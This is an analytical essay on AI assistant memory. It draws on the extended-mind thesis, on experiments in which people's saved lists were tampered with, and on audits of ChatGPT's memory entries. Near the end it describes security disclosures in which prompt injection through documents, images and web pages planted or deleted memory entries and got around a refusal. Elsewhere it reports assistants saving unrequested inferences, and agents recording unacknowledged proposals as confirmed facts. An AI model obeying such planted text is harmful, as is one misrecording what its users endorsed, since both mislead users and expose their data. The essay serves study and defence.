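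An assistant's memory is usually private, like Otto's notebook, so no one else is there to notice a mistake. But one web page can reach the assistants of everyone who asks for a summary of it. An attacker therefore does not have to break into each store separately, as Otto's intruder would, and each additional victim takes very little extra effort.

### Two readers to deceive

Otto reads his own entries, so a forger has to fool only him. With an AI assistant, the model reads the entry and the user sees an answer. A planted entry therefore works only if the model saves, retrieves and uses it, and the user then accepts the result.

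The model can read the entry but has little information about the user's life to check it against, and the user, who could spot an error, may never see the entry. If the shop owner read the note about her favourite company, she would know at once that it was false. The assistant's answer mentioned the preference, so she had a chance to object. If the assistant had used the note silently to decide which products to look up, she would have seen an ordinary list of products with nothing in it that she could recognise as false.

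The idea of the extended mind can apply to the model as well as to the user. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) compare Otto and his notebook with a language model that retrieves documents. They built a system called Digital Andy from one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models and 58 of Andy Clark's publications, which they split into 7,931 paragraphs. When someone asked a question, an app found the 20 paragraphs closest to it in meaning and gave them to the model. Asked who Otto was, the model explained the Germanic origins of the name when it worked alone, but identified the character in the thought experiment when it had the retrieved paragraphs.

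The app instructed the model to use the retrieved text in its answers without saying so, so someone who saw only the answers would have had little idea which passages they were based on. The app also had a tracing feature that listed the passages. When the system used longer sections of text and failed to recognise that Clark had a cat, the trace showed that the search had returned nothing about the cat.

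Smart and colleagues consider two reasons to doubt that the publications are part of the model's extended memory. One is that training had already given the model much of the content of Clark's work. When they told it to impersonate Clark and switched retrieval off, it answered some questions almost as well as with retrieval on. They argue that this does not matter as long as the model uses what it retrieves, just as Inga could rely on a notebook even with a good memory.

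The other reason is that Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the app, not the model, started every search. The paper concludes from this that Digital Andy is not an extended system, although according to a footnote the authors disagree on this point and the text gives the lead author's view. The objection does not apply to newer systems in which the model decides when to search.

In an assistant of that newer kind, the model is in Otto's position, and the user is like a visitor who asks Otto the way to the museum. If a stranger has altered the notebook, Otto will sincerely give her the wrong address, and she can't inspect the handwriting. The model is also less able to catch a false entry about its user than a false passage about philosophy. Smart and colleagues note that their model would not have already known the material if it had been unpublished. Facts about a private person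 are usually unpublished, so the model has probably learned nothing in training that would contradict the note about the shop owner.

The assistant's memory might still be part of the user's mind. Smart and colleagues imagine a helper, George, who retrieves information for Otto, and they suggest that Otto's mind might extend through George if George responds to Otto's requests or anticipates his needs. An assistant does both for its user. On this view, the trust conditions apply to the model and its store together, and automatic endorsement means accepting the assistant's answer. Even someone who rejects the extended mind thesis can ask how closely a user's reliance on an assistant resembles Otto's reliance on his notebook.

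### Four predictions

These philosophers did not set out to predict what happens when someone plants an entry in an assistant's memory. Applying the trust conditions to that case is an inference from their work, and it yields four predictions:

1. The better a store meets the trust conditions, the less its users check it and the more often they act on a false entry.
2. When a store is in constant use, a single false entry affects many decisions.
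3. Past endorsement cannot by itself identify tampering, because entries that an assistant writes unasked fail this condition too.
4. Warnings reduce harm only by reducing the trust that made the store count as memory.

The prediction about checking is partly true by definition, because automatic endorsement rules out checking. It is still unclear whether constant use and easy access lead people to accept entries automatically, and whether they then act on false ones they would otherwise have caught. Constant use could have the opposite effect, because someone who looks at a list ten times a day knows what should be on it and may spot an addition sooner than an occasional user would. If heavy users caught false entries as often as light users did, that would count against the prediction. Researchers also need to study both readers of the store, the user and the model, because a user who never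 checks anything is still safe from a planted entry if the model ignores it.

How far a false entry spreads depends on how soon someone discovers it. Suppose that an entry is relevant to *r* decisions, that the user follows it each time with probability *a*, and that after each decision there is an independent probability *d* that the user discovers the error and deletes the entry. The expected number of decisions it affects is then

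$$a\cdot\frac{1-(1-d)^r}{d}$$

If the user follows the entry half the time and has a 1% chance of discovering it after each decision, the entry affects about 9 of 20 relevant decisions, or about 43 of 200. If the chance of discovery is 20%, it affects about 2.5 decisions, whether there are 20 or 200. In this illustration, heavy use multiplies the harm mainly when errors stay hidden. Otto would probably make only one wasted walk because of a wrong address, while a false preference could influence purchases for years. The prediction would fail if frequent use exposed false entries so quickly that heavy users made no more bad decisions than light users, or if assistants retrieved each entry so selectively that *r* stayed small however much people used them.

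Past endorsement works as a test for Otto because he writes everything in the notebook himself. If he never accepted an entry, either someone else wrote it or he made a mistake while writing. An assistant's memory also contains entries that nobody forged and the user never accepted. If a user mentions that she teaches English and the assistant saves this, her remark arguably counts as endorsement. But the assistant may also infer from her questions that she likes short answers, which could be true and useful even though she has never thought about it. That inference fails the test, just as the marketer's note does. The test can also miss tampering, since a user may endorse a planted entry because it seems harmless.

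The test is also hard to apply, because users have to remember what they accepted, and many keep a store so that they don't have to remember. The prediction would be wrong if nearly all genuine entries came from something the user had knowingly accepted and planted ones almost never did, because an unendorsed entry would then be a good sign of tampering. An assistant that saved nothing without approval might come close to meeting this condition, if its users read what they approved.

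The prediction about warnings applies most clearly to general ones. A notice that memory may contain planted entries does not identify which ones, so users can only become more careful about all of them. By Clark's measure, this added caution makes the store less like memory. Users will spend time checking true entries and probably reject some of them. Users who ignore the notice will keep trusting the store and remain just as exposed.

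To count against this prediction, a study would have to measure how people treat true entries as well as false ones. If warned users rejected more false entries but accepted true ones as readily and quickly as before, the warning would have reduced harm without reducing trust in the rest of the store. A warning attached to one suspicious entry might achieve this, much as Temp2 ignores her thermometer only on Wednesdays. But the software would first have to identify the suspicious entry. The prediction does not cover filters that remove a false entry before either reader sees it, because they do not require users to change how they read.

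## Experiments in which people's saved lists were secretly altered

Psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Canada have secretly altered students' saved lists, which is roughly what the stranger did to Otto. They study cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid, such as a list or a file, in place of one's own memory or reasoning. In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) cite Clark and Sterelny on the danger of tampering and measure how often people notice it.

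### The extra word

In the first experiment, 72 psychology students listened to lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed each word into a text file. A researcher then switched off the screen while the student counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the screen came back on, the student wrote down the words from the list, with the file open for reference, and rated how sure they were, from 0% to 100%, that each word had been on the list.

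The researcher left the first three lists unaltered, which gave the students reason to trust the file. On the fourth list, the researcher added a word while the student was counting. The word went at the top of the file for half of the students and in the middle for the others. The lists varied in length, so students couldn't detect the addition from the number of words.

All 72 students wrote down the added word. Their mean confidence in it was 79% when it was in the middle of the list and 46% when it was at the top, compared with 89% for the real words. Position explains part of the difference, because students were also less sure of real words at the top.

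Writing the word down is weak evidence that a student believed it was correct, because nineteen students wrote it down and then gave it a confidence of 0%. They may have thought their task was to copy the file, and there was no penalty for a wrong word.

When the researchers later asked whether anything had stood out in the final list, 86% of the students with the added word in the middle showed no knowledge of the change, as did 56% of those with it at the top. The researchers then told the students that the list might contain an added word and asked them to identify it. In the middle group, 28% chose correctly, as did 53% of the top group, compared with about 5% expected from guessing. Everyone who chose wrongly picked a word they had heard.

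The third experiment removed the temptation to copy. With the file open, 120 students saw the words one at a time and rated each on a four-point scale from "definitely not presented" to "definitely presented". The added word was accepted as real by 78% of students when it was in the middle and 77% when it was at the top, and most of them gave it the highest rating. They accepted 98% of the real words. Position made no difference here, so its effect in the first experiment may have been partly chance.

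In a later test without the file, the same students accepted only 4% of words that were new to them. Risko and colleagues conclude that people rarely accept a new word unless it is in their own file. However, the tests differed slightly in that every word the students rated with the file open was real except the added one, so they could have fallen into the habit of choosing "definitely presented".

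Students who accepted the added word in the middle of the list also took longer to respond, about 1.6 seconds compared with 1.1 seconds for a real word in the same place. The difference was smaller and less certain for words at the top. Together with the lower confidence ratings, this suggests that many students who accepted the file's contents did not do so entirely automatically.

### From the file into the students' own memories

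The second experiment tested what 40 students remembered once the file was gone. The students wrote out the fourth list with the tampered file open, counted backwards again and then took a surprise test from memory. They said the added word had been on the fourth list 60% of the time, compared with 66% for words that really had been on it. They also wrongly said that 40% of the words from the third list had been on the fourth, but made this mistake with only 2.5% of the new words.

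With 40 people and one added word each, the experiment was too small to distinguish 60% from 66% reliably. In the larger third experiment, which repeated the memory test, students accepted the added word 45% of the time if it had been in the middle of the list and 50% if it had been at the top. They accepted 70% of the real words, so on average they could tell real words from added ones, but they still accepted the added word far more often than a new one.

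These students had just read the added word in the file, but they mistakenly thought they had also heard it when the list was first played. They made a similar mistake with real words from the third list, and after correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers could not clearly distinguish the two error rates in either experiment. Some of the effect may therefore be ordinary confusion about where a familiar word came from.

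That is a much smaller error than remembering an event that never happened. Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* describes a reanalysis of a 2023 experiment in which researchers tried to convince people that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. None of the participants formed a completely false memory. Many described something that had really happened to them or expressed serious doubt about the invented details.

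Even the smaller error matters for someone cleaning up a tampered store, because deleting a false entry does not remove whatever the owner has already learned from it. In the third experiment, 54% of the students who had accepted the added word with the file open also accepted it later from memory, compared with 26% of those who had rejected it.

### What a warning changed

Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, told people that a list had been altered and then altered another. In the first of three experiments, 32 students went through four lists much as before, and the researchers added a word to the fourth. The students then read a message that identified the word and said the researchers had typed it into the file. Asked whether they had noticed it, only 19% said they had. The researchers then added another word to the fifth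 list.

Acceptance of the added word fell from 94% on the fourth list to 72% on the fifth. The researchers compared it with the real word directly before it in the file, which every student accepted both times.

In the second experiment, 160 people recruited online took a recall test, typing only the words they believed had been on the list. Half received the notice after the fourth list. Recall of the added word fell from 78% to 41% in this group and from 65% to 58% in the group without a notice. The groups had done the same things up to that point, so the difference in their starting rates was probably due to chance, and it makes the notice look somewhat more effective than it was. On the fifth list alone, the groups differed by 17 percentage points.

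The third experiment used another 160 people and left out the notice. After three lists, the researchers told half of them that they would not have the file for the next test, then gave it to them anyway. In this group, 44% recalled the added word, compared with 66% of those who had expected the file. When asked to pick out the added word, 75% of those told they would not have the file did so, compared with 54% of the others.

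The likely explanation is that people learn a list more thoroughly when they expect to need their own memory. *Let it go*, a paper on trusted reminders, describes earlier research in which people who expected outside help put less effort into learning and then did worse without it. It also cautions that the worse performance may have other causes, such as surprise. Surprise could matter here too, because an unexpected chance to use the file may have made people suspicious of it.

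The results of Pereira and colleagues for both kinds of word were as follows:

| Experiment and condition | Accepted or recalled the added word | Accepted or recalled the real word before it |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1, before the notice | 94% | 100% |
| 1, after the notice | 72% | 100% |
| 2, notice group, fourth list | 78% | 93% |
| 2, notice group, fifth list | 41% | 90% |
| 2, no notice, fourth list | 65% | 94% |
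| 2, no notice, fifth list | 58% | 88% |
| 3, expected the file | 66% | 94% |
| 3, did not expect the file | 44% | 91% |

These results partly support the prediction that the better a store meets the trust conditions, the less people check it and the more false entries they accept. Giving people a reason to distrust the file, or telling them they would not have access to it, made them accept fewer false words. In both online experiments, people who said they had relied more on the file were also more likely to recall the added word. But they described their strategy after the test, so those who caught the word may have inferred that they had been using their own memory.

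The experiments did not vary how long people had used the file. Every participant had three unaltered lists before the first tampering, so the results cannot show whether months of constant use would make people less careful or help them spot a change.

### Better judgement or less trust

The effect of the notice is harder to reconcile with the prediction that warnings reduce harm only by reducing trust in the store. The notice made people much less likely to accept the added word, but hardly less likely to accept the real one. Pereira and colleagues take this as a sign that it mainly helped people tell the two apart, rather than making them sceptical of everything in the file.

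Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate good judgement from general caution, and it gives a rough way to check this. Let *H* be the share of real words that people accept and *F* the share of false ones. Their ability to tell the two apart is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In the notice group of the second experiment, *H* was 93% and *F* was 78% on the fourth list, so *d′* was about 0.7. If the notice had only made people more reluctant to accept words in general, *d′* would have stayed the same, and the fall in *F* to 41% would have brought *H* down to about 68%. But *H* was still 90%, and *d′* had risen to about 1.5.

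This calculation assumes that familiarity varies in the same way for real words and false ones. That may be wrong, since people had typed the real words only a minute or so earlier, and nearly all of those words may have felt very familiar. People could then have become much more suspicious of the file and still accepted the real words, because they remembered them without the file. Pereira and colleagues also consider this possibility. Scores for real words were so close to the maximum that they were a poor measure of how far trust in the file had fallen.

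The two explanations have different consequences for an assistant's memory. A user may remember a true entry from eight months ago no better than a planted one, and a general warning would then make the user more suspicious of both. The notice may have worked so well at Waterloo because participants had fresh memories to check the file against.

People who were cautious without a warning did recall fewer of the real words. In the second experiment, those who rejected the added word on the fourth list had recalled 80% of the real words on the first three lists, compared with 93% for those who accepted it. In the third experiment, the figures were 78% and 92%. This pattern is closer to the prediction.

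A warning may also help after someone has taken in false information. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026), 309 people watched four videos with similar plots and later received false details in another person's account. Those who were then warned accepted fewer of the false details in a recognition test.

### How a word list differs from an assistant's memory

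*How 'offloading' information could expose our memories to manipulation* (2019), from the University of Waterloo, compares the students' file to the information people store on their smartphones. The comparison is reasonable, but the experiments were artificial in ways that could have made tampering easier or harder to notice.

People would probably recognise a false note about their job or allergies when they read it, because it contradicts what they know about themselves, whereas an extra word in a list of unrelated words contradicts nothing. Risko and colleagues suspect that the lack of a theme helped their added words blend in, and that "apple" would stand out in a list of words about sleep. But they expect that people would readily accept an added word that suited the theme. A planted preference for a plausible brand of software would be similar to a word that suits the theme.

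Participants also consulted the list less than a minute after typing it, whereas people may return to a note after months. Risko and colleagues therefore think their experiments almost certainly underestimate how vulnerable people are in daily life. They also describe an experiment by Cochran and colleagues (2016) in which people witnessed a crime, reported what they had seen and later read doctored versions of their own reports. The doctored details influenced what they said afterwards. False memories seem to have been less common in that experiment despite its much longer delays, although the two studies measured them differently. Unlike the Waterloo students, who knew they would use the file, the witnesses had not expected to need their reports again.

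Students had nothing at stake when they accepted the added word, and they might have looked more carefully if a mistake could have made them lose money or miss an appointment. The experiments also do not show how often someone who accepts a false entry goes on to make a decision because of it, which is the other half of the prediction about trust. In the online experiments, the researchers excluded and replaced people who had typed too few of the words or had been doing something else at the same time, so the remaining participants were probably more attentive than someone glancing at a phone.

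The biggest difference between these experiments and an AI assistant's memory is that the participants had typed every genuine entry themselves. Typing a word helps people remember it, and the added word was the only one in the file that they had never accepted. Participants who remembered what they had typed could therefore detect the tampering without error by checking whether they had accepted each word. This check is much less reliable when the assistant writes the entries.

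People may also forget which work was their own. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people, most of whom used AI at least several times a week, produced ideas and texts with and without AI. When later asked which ones they had come up with or written alone, they made mistakes. Someone who cannot recall whether they wrote a sentence will also have trouble recalling whether they approved a memory entry.

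### False details in conversation

The Waterloo participants read the altered file directly, whereas an assistant's user often sees only the reply. Several experiments have tested how false details supplied by a chatbot affect people's memories, but none involved tampering with a chatbot's persistent memory.

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article and then divided them into five groups. One group went straight to the questions. Two read an honest or misleading summary of the article, and two discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in the UK, and that the chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The misleading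 versions mixed false points with true ones.

Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had been in the article, of which ten were genuine and five were false. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest genuine ones. They were also less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups. Planted details can therefore make people doubt things they had read correctly, as well as believe things that are false.

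The result for misleading summaries is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, they also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington found a large effect with summaries of videos. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that misleading AI summaries, even without a conversation, reduced eyewitnesses' accuracy from 84% to 45%.

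Altered pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), which the MIT Media Lab summarises, 200 people viewed a set of images and later saw either the same images or AI-altered versions. AI-generated videos made from altered images led to about twice as many false recollections as the unaltered images did. People also use their photo collections as an external record of what happened, and photo software increasingly offers to edit the pictures it stores.

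An earlier experiment may help explain why conversation might be especially persuasive. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of a shop robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false assumption, such as that the robbers had arrived by car when they had come on foot. One group answered in an online form, another answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and a third talked to a chatbot built on a language model and instructed to agree with each answer and elaborate on it. If someone accepted that the robbers had come by car, this third chatbot praised their attention to detail and described what the camera might have recorded.

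When the researchers tested everyone's memory of the video, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot had false memories on 36% of the five critical points, compared with 27% for the scripted chatbot, 22% for the form and 11% for people who had answered no misleading questions. The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the difference between them probably comes from the agreeable chatbot's encouragement. An assistant could reinforce a planted entry in the same way by repeating it and building on it.

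A week later, the rate of false memories among people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot was almost unchanged at 37%, but the rate among people who had answered no misleading questions had risen to 20%. Unlike the later study of articles, this one found no difference between the groups in how confident people were in their true memories.

Chan and colleagues also found that people with less experience of chatbots formed more false memories, which suggests that regular use may teach some caution. But people who were more familiar with AI technology in general formed more false memories too, which suggests the opposite.

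## ChatGPT's memory and what its users know about it

The participants in the Waterloo experiments had typed every genuine word in their files. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, ask for very few of the entries in its memory, and some are surprised to learn what it has saved. OpenAI added memory before its main competitors did, so its users have had the longest time to get used to the feature.

### From a list of notes to a rewritten summary

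OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of users in February 2024. These users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself", according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). That September, OpenAI extended memory to free users and most paying ones, and added an on-screen notice, "Memory updated", in response to testers' feedback.

In April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations as well as the saved entries. In June, free users got a version that covered only recent chats. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* that the closest thing to an official announcement of the April change seemed to be a tweet.

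OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, explains that the 2025 change introduced a background process, called dreaming, that reads across many conversations and selects what to remember. A stronger version now underlies ChatGPT's memory. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the company added a control called memory sources, which shows some of the context behind a personalised answer.

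The controls changed along with the memory:

| From | What ChatGPT could draw on | What users could view | What users could change or switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Saved entries | A list of entries in settings | Delete one entry or all of them; turn memory off |
| September 2024 | Saved entries | The list, and a notice linking to it after each update | As before |
| April 2025 | Saved entries and past chats | The list; for past chats, what ChatGPT said when asked | Separate switches for saved entries and past chats |
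| May 2026 | Also uploaded files, and Gmail if connected | Some of the sources behind an answer | Correct or delete outdated entries |
| June 2026 | Also a summary that the software keeps rewriting | A summary page that may omit details | Correct the summary, add to it or ask ChatGPT not to mention parts of it |

Users therefore have more controls than in 2024, but a less complete view of what ChatGPT remembers. The original list showed each saved entry, while the summary page gives what OpenAI calls a "high-level view". OpenAI's help page does not mention any notice to users when the background process revises something. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* advises readers to check the summary for wrong assumptions, which are harder to spot than wrong facts that a user once stated.

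Some of the controls also do less than their names suggest. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a topic less often but does not delete its source. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Temporary chats never used memory in 2024, but by late 2026 users who wanted to keep existing memories out had to choose an "Unpersonalized" temporary chat before starting.

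Users can go back to the older list where the option is available, and some prefer it. A user called Deltarune objected to the new page in the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*. Someone replied that saved memories would remain a separate store under the user's control.

### What ChatGPT saves

OpenAI now says the early system needed strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, before it saved anything. Users' own records suggest that it usually saved memories without an instruction.

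Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the US. They recruited 80 people through the platform Prolific, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants requested copies of their ChatGPT data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them for research. Sixty-five of the participants had at least one memory entry.

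The exported data include a record of each time the model used its memory tool. For each saved entry, the researchers searched the user's message just before it for phrases such as "remember", "save" and "note that". They found an explicit request in only 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without being asked. By this measure, 40 of the 65 people had never requested an entry.

The search may have missed some requests, because the paper's listed trigger phrases are in English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But a larger audit with a more international sample, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found even fewer requests. OpenAI's GPT-5 labeled 12,112 entries from 766 users, and only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them. Garimella calls the work a first pass that still needs manual checking.

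Garimella found that about 65% of the entries contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how someone works. The exceptions included a student's database password, and more than a quarter of the users had entries that identified other people. In the smaller sample, 7% of entries contained information that the GDPR specially protects, most often about health, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. About half of the entries described the user's state of mind, usually a wish or a goal.

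Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. This figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, which includes earlier memories, so a memory can score well and still be wrong. The share is 47% when each memory is compared only with the message that prompted it.

In a second, more informative test, the researchers used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each entry followed from the user's full history, and they checked a sample of its ratings by hand. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One weakly supported entry recorded that a user liked Nirvana, when the user had only asked for similar bands. Some of the low ratings were probably unfair, because the information may have come from an uploaded file that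 GPT-4o had no access to.

### Whether users know what is there

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. They also saw its memory as detailed, accurate and unable to forget. Users who believe this have less reason to check the memory for errors.

Other users misunderstand how the memory works. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted for only one conversation, and others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. Several admitted they did not know how it worked, and one was not sure it existed. A person who thinks memory ends with the conversation may start a new chat to get away from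 a bad answer, but a false entry in persistent memory would carry over to the new one.

One participant in these interviews had switched memory on and "never opened the management interface". The same person complained that ChatGPT showed when it saved a new memory but never showed which memories it had used in an answer. The interviews took place before OpenAI introduced memory sources, which partly address this complaint.

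More users know about ChatGPT's memory than know what it contains. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) is a study of how personal information affects software that people create with ChatGPT. Of its 20 participants, 17 were familiar with ChatGPT's personalisation, though some of them questioned whether particular memories were appropriate to keep.

People can also object to a memory entry when they know what it says. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents in which 146 people had told an AI assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. The survey accepted only people who had had this experience, so it cannot show how common the wish is. Xu and colleagues point out that users must discover that the assistant has kept an item before they can delete it individually.

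None of these studies measured how many users open the memory page, how often they return or how many entries they correct, and OpenAI's descriptions of the feature don't give these figures either. Some interviewees never look at the page, but the interview studies had only 18 or 20 participants each, too few to show whether this is typical.

### How far users rely on it

Researchers have more evidence about how people rely on ChatGPT's advice than about how they rely on its memory. Garimella had a language model look for signs of reliance in the memory entries of 577 users who had at least three each. It found signs that 13.5% relied on ChatGPT for financial advice and 11.1% for medical advice. One entry in Dash and colleagues' sample described a user who depended heavily on ChatGPT's recommendations because of money problems and limited access to doctors. Garimella's figures cover only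 what ChatGPT happened to save, and a model's reading of a few short notes is weak evidence about how someone makes decisions.

A Google DeepMind experiment tested the effect of memory more directly, though not with ChatGPT. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received a summary of each user's earlier conversations, another group's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third group's received no information about the user.

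After the last session, everyone had to find alternative uses for a household item. An AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible, and the researchers led participants to believe that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than people whose chatbot had no memory, but they accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, by about half a suggestion per person. The researchers had not planned this second comparison and did not correct it for the number of tests they ran, so the difference may be due to chance.

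Repeated use had a clearer effect than memory. In all three groups, people rated the chatbot as more competent and useful over time and became more willing to follow its advice. Memory did not speed this up. However, the study lasted only five days, and a summary of four earlier chats is little compared with two years of ChatGPT use.

### Constant use and easy access

Otto consults his notebook almost every time it might help, and some people use ChatGPT nearly as often. OpenAI keeps adding ways to reach it. Since October 2026, some US subscribers have been able to text their "dot", an agent that works for them in the background. OpenAI says the dot has the same memory by text as in the app.

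But someone can use an assistant often without using its memory often, because ChatGPT looks up personal context only when this seems likely to improve an answer. Users also remember much of what it stores, such as their job or home city, so these entries mainly save them typing, unlike Otto's notebook, which replaces a memory he has lost.

Some stored entries do save users from having to remember things. In one of OpenAI's examples, a diver asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and ChatGPT fills in the camera, the housing and two models of flash. A diver who gets used to this may stop keeping track of the model numbers. A heavy user could meet the condition of constant use for information like this, but the studies of stored entries do not show how many people use ChatGPT's memory this way.

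ChatGPT's memory meets the condition of easy access if the user only needs its answers, since getting them takes just a question. It meets the condition less well if the user needs to see what those answers are based on. Otto can turn to any page of his notebook and see everything on it, while a ChatGPT user sees a summary that may leave things out and a list of sources that may be incomplete.

### An adviser or a memory

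Automatic endorsement is harder to establish, because there is a good case that most users treat ChatGPT as another party, like an adviser or a colleague, whose opinions they weigh. Chen and colleagues' interviewees contrasted its memory with human memory, and thought both helped to build relationships. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants hoped it would be like "someone who knows you". In *Biased or Personalized?*, participants edited what ChatGPT produced to fit what they wanted.

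The DeepMind results are also consistent with this. People became more willing to take the chatbot's advice as they got to know it, as they might with a new accountant. They turned down impossible suggestions about as often whether or not it had a memory. After five days, people whose chatbot remembered them were slightly less inclined than the third group to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable.

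ChatGPT users were not asked in any of these studies whether they regard its memory as their own, so the claim about most users is an inference, but it is the more likely description of how people use ChatGPT today. If it is right, ChatGPT's memory is closer to an adviser's client file than to Otto's notebook, and on Clark's account it is not part of most users' minds.

People who treat ChatGPT as an adviser may weigh its recommendations without questioning the memory behind them. The shop owner, for example, might compare prices and read reviews but not ask why the recommended product was on the shortlist. Treating ChatGPT as an adviser therefore protects people best when a planted memory leads to advice they can recognise as bad, and much less when the advice is plausible. Plausible advice is also where the DeepMind experiment found its only hint that memory made people more accepting.

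### Past endorsement when the assistant writes the entries

Feng and Liu (2025), in *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era*, argue that personalised AI changes what counts as external memory. Traditional accounts require a person to record something on purpose and be able to retrieve it later. Feng and Liu propose that when an AI system has enough personal data, the test should be whether it can construct the person's beliefs, wishes and other attitudes. They compiled a dataset including five years of continuous audio recordings and report that AI systems can reconstruct such attitudes from it.

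That describes well what ChatGPT's background process does, but it doesn't show that the result belongs to the user's memory. A good biographer with five years of recordings could also work out much of what a person believed, and nobody would call the biography the person's memory. Replacing past endorsement with Feng and Liu's criterion would also remove the condition that kept the stranger's forged address from counting as Otto's belief.

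If endorsement remains a condition, the share of ChatGPT's memory that meets it depends on how endorsement is defined. On a strict reading, the user must have wanted the information stored, as Otto did when he wrote down the address. Only about 4% of the entries in Dash and colleagues' sample clearly meet that standard.

On a looser reading, an entry passes if ChatGPT saved it because the user once said it. Up to 77% of entries might then pass, the share that GPT-4o rated as stated or paraphrased. The true figure is probably lower, because people also type things they do not believe, such as when they draft a story or ask a question for a friend. Inferred entries, such as the one about Nirvana, fail on either reading.

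These figures support the prediction that past endorsement cannot by itself identify tampering. The 65 people had an average of about 32 entries each. Although nobody had planted them, about 30 of those would look suspicious on the strict reading and about seven on the looser one. Security researchers have planted entries in this memory, but a user who found an entry she had never stated would most likely be seeing one of ChatGPT's inferences and would have no good reason to suspect an attack.

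An assistant's suggestions can also end up in memory as facts about the user. One person in Dash and colleagues' sample asked ChatGPT to replace someone's occupation, travel writer and photographer, with something more interesting. ChatGPT then saved a memory that the occupation was now creative director of a sustainable fashion brand. The request had not mentioned that job, so ChatGPT probably suggested it.

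*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested two other agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When they stored a proposal that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user between 86% and 100% of the time. The study did not cover ChatGPT, but it shows how a memory entry can look endorsed when the user never responded to the idea.

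Dreaming makes the condition even harder to apply, because both audits covered individually saved entries, while this newer process also revises memories after the user has supplied the information. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT in May that she is going to Singapore in July. She has endorsed that statement, and it is in memory because she made it. In August, the software changes it to say that she went. If she had cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the memory would now be false even though no outsider had changed it.

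## Security disclosures about ChatGPT's and Gemini's memory

ChatGPT can save false memories on its own, but an outsider can also choose which false memory it saves. In May 2024, about three months after OpenAI began testing memory, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that outsiders could do this in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

Rehberger had ChatGPT read a Google document from a connected account, an uploaded image and a web page. Text in the document or the image could add entries to memory. ChatGPT at first refused to save anything from the web page, and Rehberger suspected that OpenAI had quietly strengthened its defences there. He later got around them, but only sometimes. With a single prompt injection he could plant dozens of entries or delete all of the user's entries.

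The user would have seen the notice "Memory updated" above ChatGPT's reply and could have clicked it to read the new entry. Rehberger advised users to watch for this notice. But the notice also appeared for the many genuine entries that ChatGPT saved without being asked, so it would not have looked unusual after a summary. A user who ignored it would have kept the false entry.

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue", meaning it did not consider the problem a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed and said he would like to understand the reasoning. He recommended that ChatGPT stop using its tools automatically once a conversation contains outside material, and that it always ask before deleting all of a user's memories.

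### SpAIware

In June 2024, Rehberger sent OpenAI a second demonstration, which combined memory with a flaw OpenAI had known about since April 2023. The flaw let an attacker get ChatGPT to send text from a conversation to an outside server. OpenAI added a check to the web version in December 2023, but the iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps came out in 2024 with the same flaw.

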